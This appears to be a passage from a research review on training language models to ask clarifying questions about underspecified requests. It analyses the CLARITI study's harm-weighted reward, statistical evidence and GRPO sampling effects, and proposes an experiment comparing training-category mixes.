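
None of the three mixes considers how quickly a model learns each category. A simple formula shows why this matters:

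expected harm = Σ f_c × h_c × (1 − q_c)

If training on one category doesn't affect the others, the next episode is most useful in the category where it most increases f_c × h_c × q_c, where f_c is how often gaps occur in category c, h_c is the harm from one unfilled gap, and q_c is the share of those gaps that the model recovers. A common and harmful gap needs no more episodes if the model already asks about it every time. This conclusion comes from a calculation, not an experiment, and transfer between categories would change it.

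### How CLARITI ranks missing information

The closest thing to a test of harm weighting is CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026). CLARITI asks questions about software issues, which are bug reports or change requests. It asks all its questions in one message, a simulated user answers, and a separate agent then writes the code.

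The researchers began with 112 issues that expert reviewers had rated as highly underspecified. They used the reviewers' explanations to define six categories of missing information, then checked 50 more issues and needed no new categories. The table shows the share each category would have in each mix. The researchers did not build training sets with these shares.

| Category | Example of a missing detail | Balanced | By frequency | By harm |
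|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 17% | 39% | 34% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 17% | 22% | 18% |
| Version or environment | The Python version | 17% | 2% | 16% |
| Reproduction steps | The command that triggers the bug | 17% | 7% | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct return value | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| External references | The content of a linked page | 17% | 9% | 7% |

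The frequency column may have the figures for error information and expected behaviour swapped. The paper's table lists error information as missing from 65% of the 112 issues and expected behaviour from 33%, but the text reverses these figures. If the text is right, expected behaviour should have the 39% share and error information the 20% share. The researchers argue that the most common gap is not the most harmful one, but this is true only if the text is right, because error information is both according to the table.

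To estimate harm, the researchers had GPT-5 write three versions of each of 500 complete issues, omitting one to three categories of information. An agent using the Seed-OSS model attempted 700 of these versions without asking questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete issues. An issue counted as solved if the agent's code passed all the project's tests.

They then trained statistical models to predict success from the categories present in each version, and used Shapley values to measure how much each category contributed to the predictions. A category's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that category is added, taken over every order in which the categories could be added. For example, predicted success might be 20% with neither error information nor implementation details, 40% with only error information, 30% with only implementation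 details, and 44% with both. Error information raises predicted success by 20 points if added first and 14 if added second, so its value is 17 points. Implementation details raise it by 10 or 4 points, so their value is 7. The two values add up to the total gain of 24 points.

Error information had the highest average value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098). Expected behaviour had 0.057 and external references 0.036. There are several reasons to treat this ranking cautiously:

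- The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers describe the order as a trend, not a statistically significant ranking.
- They averaged the absolute sizes of the values, so a category gets the same weight whether its information helped the agent or confused it.
- Their statistical models predicted success with more than 80% accuracy, which they compare with 52% for always guessing the more common outcome. But if the agent failed on 76.3% of these versions, always predicting failure would be right 76.3% of the time. The models may therefore have learned only a little about which categories matter.

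### CLARITI's training and reward

For the training data, DeepSeek-V3 removed information from real software issues, identified what was missing and wrote questions about it. The issues came from different projects than those in the test. The researchers used the resulting 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B and another 1,000 issues for reinforcement learning with GRPO, with eight attempts per issue.

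After fine-tuning, the model often asked about details already in the issue, or asked general questions that would fit almost any issue. The reward for reinforcement learning therefore has four stages, each with a score between 0 and 1:

| Stage | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Share of questions that the unclear issue doesn't already answer |
| Diversity | Share of questions that differ from each other and from recent questions about other issues |
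| Answerability | Share of questions that the complete issue can answer |
| Task relevance | Average weight of the categories that the questions ask about |

If a set of questions scores below 0.5 on non-redundancy or diversity, it scores zero on the later stages. The final reward is the average of the four scores, so the category weights determine only a quarter of the reward.

The paper gives two sets of category weights. The main text uses the shares shown above under "By harm", and an appendix lists 1.0 for error information, 0.60 for implementation details, 0.59 for version or environment, 0.58 for expected behaviour, 0.42 for reproduction steps and 0.23 for external references. Applying the appendix weights to CLARITI's questions gives a relevance score of 0.62, which matches the published score, so the researchers probably used these weights. They give expected behaviour more weight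 than reproduction steps, whereas the main text gives it less.

One test issue concerned unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots (error information), an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. With the appendix weights, the relevance score is (1.0 + 0.42 + 0.59) ÷ 3 = 0.67. If the questions score 1 on each of the other three stages, the total reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) ÷ 4 = 0.92.

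But if the model asked only for screenshots, its relevance score and total reward would both be 1.0. The formula averages the weights instead of adding them, so it favours a few questions about the top category and gives no credit for covering more of the gaps.

### What CLARITI achieved

The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 underspecified issues, with the same coding agent throughout. They also trained versions without the answerability or relevance stage.

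| Method | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
| CLARITI without answerability | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| CLARITI without category weights | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
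| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| Complete issue | 41.6% | 0 | – | – |

CLARITI's questions clearly helped. It solved 36 more issues than the agent did without questions, a gain of 14.4 percentage points (95% interval about 6.5 to 22.3). It did about as well as GPT-5, solving only three more issues, but asked 41% fewer questions.

CLARITI also asked about different things. The table below gives each category's share of all questions and the implied average number of questions per issue.

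| Category | GPT-5, share | CLARITI, share | GPT-5, per issue | CLARITI, per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 10.2% | 26.4% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Implementation details | 16.4% | 12.3% | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Version or environment | 19.5% | 16.1% | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Reproduction steps | 30.2% | 19.6% | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| Expected behaviour | 21.5% | 16.7% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| External references | 2.2% | 5.5% | 0.11 | 0.17 |

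Error information made up 2.6 times as large a share of CLARITI's questions as of GPT-5's, but CLARITI produced only about 1.5 times as many of these questions per issue. Much of the difference in shares comes from CLARITI producing fewer questions in most other categories. The differences in share also don't match the weights closely. CLARITI's share was smaller than GPT-5's for implementation details, which had the second-highest weight, and larger for external references, which had the lowest.

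### Did the category weights cause the gain?

The comparison with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of the weights, because the two models differ in many other ways. The better comparison is with the version of CLARITI trained without category weights, which solved 80 issues instead of 92. That 4.8-point difference is small for a test of 250 issues. If the two results were independent, the standard error would be:

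√(0.368 × 0.632 ÷ 250 + 0.320 × 0.680 ÷ 250) = 0.042

The 95% interval is then 4.8 ± 8.3 points, or roughly −3.5 to 13.1, so the weights could have had no effect or been slightly harmful.

Both versions attempted the same issues, so comparing them issue by issue would be more precise, but the paper gives only the totals. With those totals, the difference would pass the usual 5% significance threshold only if the versions had different outcomes on 30 issues or fewer, for example if only full CLARITI solved 21 of them and only the other version solved nine. The outcomes could easily have differed on more issues than that, because a coding agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with the same information.

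The weighted version also asked 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 2.2 without the weights, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions rather than from asking about better categories. The relevance score rose only from 0.596 to 0.622, and the researchers don't report which categories the unweighted version asked about.

The evidence for rewarding answerable questions is stronger, since removing that stage lowered performance by 12.4 points, with an interval of about 4.4 to 20.4. But the answerability score doesn't fully explain this drop, because GPT-5 Nano solved 29.6% of the issues with almost the same answerability score as the version without that stage.

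All the reinforcement learning used the same training issues, so the researchers varied the reward for asking about each category but not how often that category was missing from the data. A training set weighted by harm might have a different effect, because it would give the model more practice with the damaging gaps instead of encouraging it to ask about error information in every issue.

### Why equal numbers of episodes may not give equal learning

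Even if two categories have the same number of episodes, a model trained with GRPO can learn much more from one than the other, because it learns nothing from an episode whose attempts all earn the same reward. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. With G independent attempts:

probability that all fail = (1 − p)^G

probability that all succeed = p^G

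With eight attempts per episode, as in CLARITI's training, 1,000 episodes would give these results:

| Success rate (p) | All attempts fail | All attempts succeed | Episodes that teach something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | Almost never | 149 |
| 0.10 | 43% | Almost never | 570 |
| 0.30 | 6% | Almost never | 942 |
| 0.90 | Almost never | 43% | 570 |

If the model recovers a missing date in 30% of attempts and an unstated goal in 2%, about six times as many date episodes as goal episodes in a balanced set would teach it something. This ratio is derived from the training method, and no study has measured it for categories of underspecified requests.

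The imbalance can be even larger in the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) shows that the average reward variance within a group is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. That gives 0.017 for the goals and 0.184 for the dates, about 11 times as much.

The calculation also assumes that every episode in a category is equally hard. *I-SDPO* (2026) notes that when difficulty varies, the probability has to be averaged over the tasks. For example, a 2% success rate could mean that the model succeeds in 20% of attempts on a tenth of the episodes and never on the rest. All eight attempts would then fail in about 92% of episodes, compared with 85% if every episode were equally hard.

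Partial rewards reduce the problem when they give credit for progress on the difficult category itself. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems that lacked a necessary fact. They gave a reward of 1.0 for asking about the missing fact, 0.6 for an answer that depended on its value, and 0.3 for saying that the problem had no definite answer. Stating an unsupported assumption earned −0.3, and silently inventing a value earned −1.0. With these rewards, the model can learn from a group of attempts even if none of them asks a question, as long as some recognise the gap and others invent a value.

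Partial credit for other details is less useful. In the restaurant episode, if no attempt asks about vegans, the model learns only about the date, the budget and the other items it recovered.

A builder can also sample more attempts per episode. With 32 attempts, the number Pranav M R and colleagues used, the chance that all fail at p = 0.02 drops from 85% to 52%. Or the builder can use supervised fine-tuning first, so that the model sometimes succeeds before reinforcement learning begins.

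Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found this kind of imbalance when they trained one model on number, logic and pattern puzzles. Groups with identical rewards were much more common for the pattern puzzles than for the logic puzzles, so the pattern puzzles contributed less to training than their intended share. The researchers' sampler discards such groups and draws more tasks until each type has its target number of useful ones. In the example above, it would generate about 6.7 episodes for each useful goal episode, but only 1.06 for each useful date episode.

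They combined this sampler with a method that gives more weight to tasks on which the model does badly or improves slowly. Together, the two raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over ordinary GRPO. But when they based the weights only on the lowest current score, nearly all the weight went to one task at a time and the others received too little training. A builder who constantly shifts episodes to the worst category could have the same problem.

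### Experiments that changed the training data

Several studies changed the composition of their training data, but none tested different category mixes for clarification while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | What changed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | Share of problems with a missing fact: 10%, 30% or 50% | The six types of gap always had equal chances of selection |
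| *A Small Model Asks Better* | Whether training included clear requests that look ambiguous | All the ambiguous requests stayed the same |
| *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* | Shares of two kinds of logic problem | The problems did not involve clarifying questions |

The share of unclear requests in the training data matters as well as the mix of categories. Tong and colleagues trained models on 10,000 problems and scored how well they handled missing facts. The models scored 28.3 when 10% of the training problems had missing facts, 43.8 at 30% and 53.2 at 50%. Over the same range, accuracy on complete school maths problems fell from 92.5% to 90.1% and then 82.1%. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous questions for every clear one.

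The kind of clear request used in training also matters. If someone asks "What are their capabilities?" just after the assistant has described bots, the question looks ambiguous but isn't. *A Small Model Asks Better* reports that removing such examples from training lowered accuracy on them from 87.3% to 35.4%, because the model asked too often, and raised accuracy on ambiguous requests from 84.6% to 97.1%. The removal also made the training set about a fifth smaller, but having less data wouldn't by itself explain the improvement on ambiguous requests.

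*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) has the most suitable design for studying this question. It kept the training total close to 220,000 tasks and varied the shares of deductive problems (working out what follows from given facts) and abductive problems (finding an explanation for given facts). A mix of 140,000 deductive and 60,000 abductive problems gave the best overall result, and mixtures were more reliable than training on one kind alone. A larger abductive share improved abductive performance but sometimes reduced performance on other tasks. A similar experiment with clarifying questions would show directly whether training should cover the ambiguity categories equally.

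### An experiment that could settle the question

An experiment could settle this question by training copies of one model on the same number of episodes and varying only the category mix. It could cover four kinds of ambiguity (lexical, referential, attachment and scope) and four kinds of unstated information (parameters, goals, constraints and preferences). Booking and database tasks would suit the experiment because a program can check the results.

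Before training, the researchers would estimate frequencies from real requests, with two people labelling each one. They would estimate harm by removing one kind of detail at a time from complete requests and measuring how often an agent then failed or broke a rule. The training would have these arms:

| Arm | Share of each category |
|---|---|
| Balanced | Equal numbers of episodes |
| Frequency-matched | In proportion to how often the gap occurs |
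| Harm-weighted | In proportion to the damage from one unfilled gap |
| Balanced by learning | Equal numbers of episodes in which attempts earn different rewards |

The last arm would test the GRPO derivation. If it beat the ordinary balanced arm on difficult categories, unequal learning would be a problem in practice. This arm would have to generate extra episodes to find enough useful ones, so the researchers should report how much compute they used and run a second comparison in which all the arms get the same number of useful episodes.

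Each unclear episode would have only one gap, so its category would be certain. Every arm would use the same reward, strict user simulator and share of clear requests, including some that look ambiguous. The researchers would also need enough episodes that no arm had to repeat those from the rare categories.

To measure transfer, researchers would leave two categories out of every arm, such as scope ambiguity and unstated constraints, and rescale the shares of the remaining categories. They would then repeat the training with another pair left out, such as referential ambiguity and preferences. To calculate the transfer share, they would compare these models with separate models trained on each omitted category.

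The main measures would be:

- the share of gaps in each category that the model recovers by asking
- how often it asks about matched clear requests
- how often the final result is correct and obeys the user's rules
- how many questions the user has to answer

A model has an advantage on a test that weights the categories the same way its training did, whether by how often they occur or by how much damage the gaps cause. The test set should therefore have an equal number of requests per category, and the researchers should calculate the overall score three times, once with equal weights, once weighted by frequency and once weighted by harm.

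The test also has to be much larger than CLARITI's. The researchers would need roughly 1,400 tasks per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference when about 35% of tasks succeed. They would need fewer if they compared the arms task by task. They should also train each arm several times, because two training runs on the same data can give different results.

If asking for clarification is mostly a general habit, as AskBench's results partly suggest, all the arms should do about equally well on the omitted categories. If it is instead a set of separate skills, every arm should do badly on those categories, and the mix would determine which of the trained categories the model learns to ask about. The mix would matter most if one arm found more of the missing information in the omitted categories without asking more often about clear requests.
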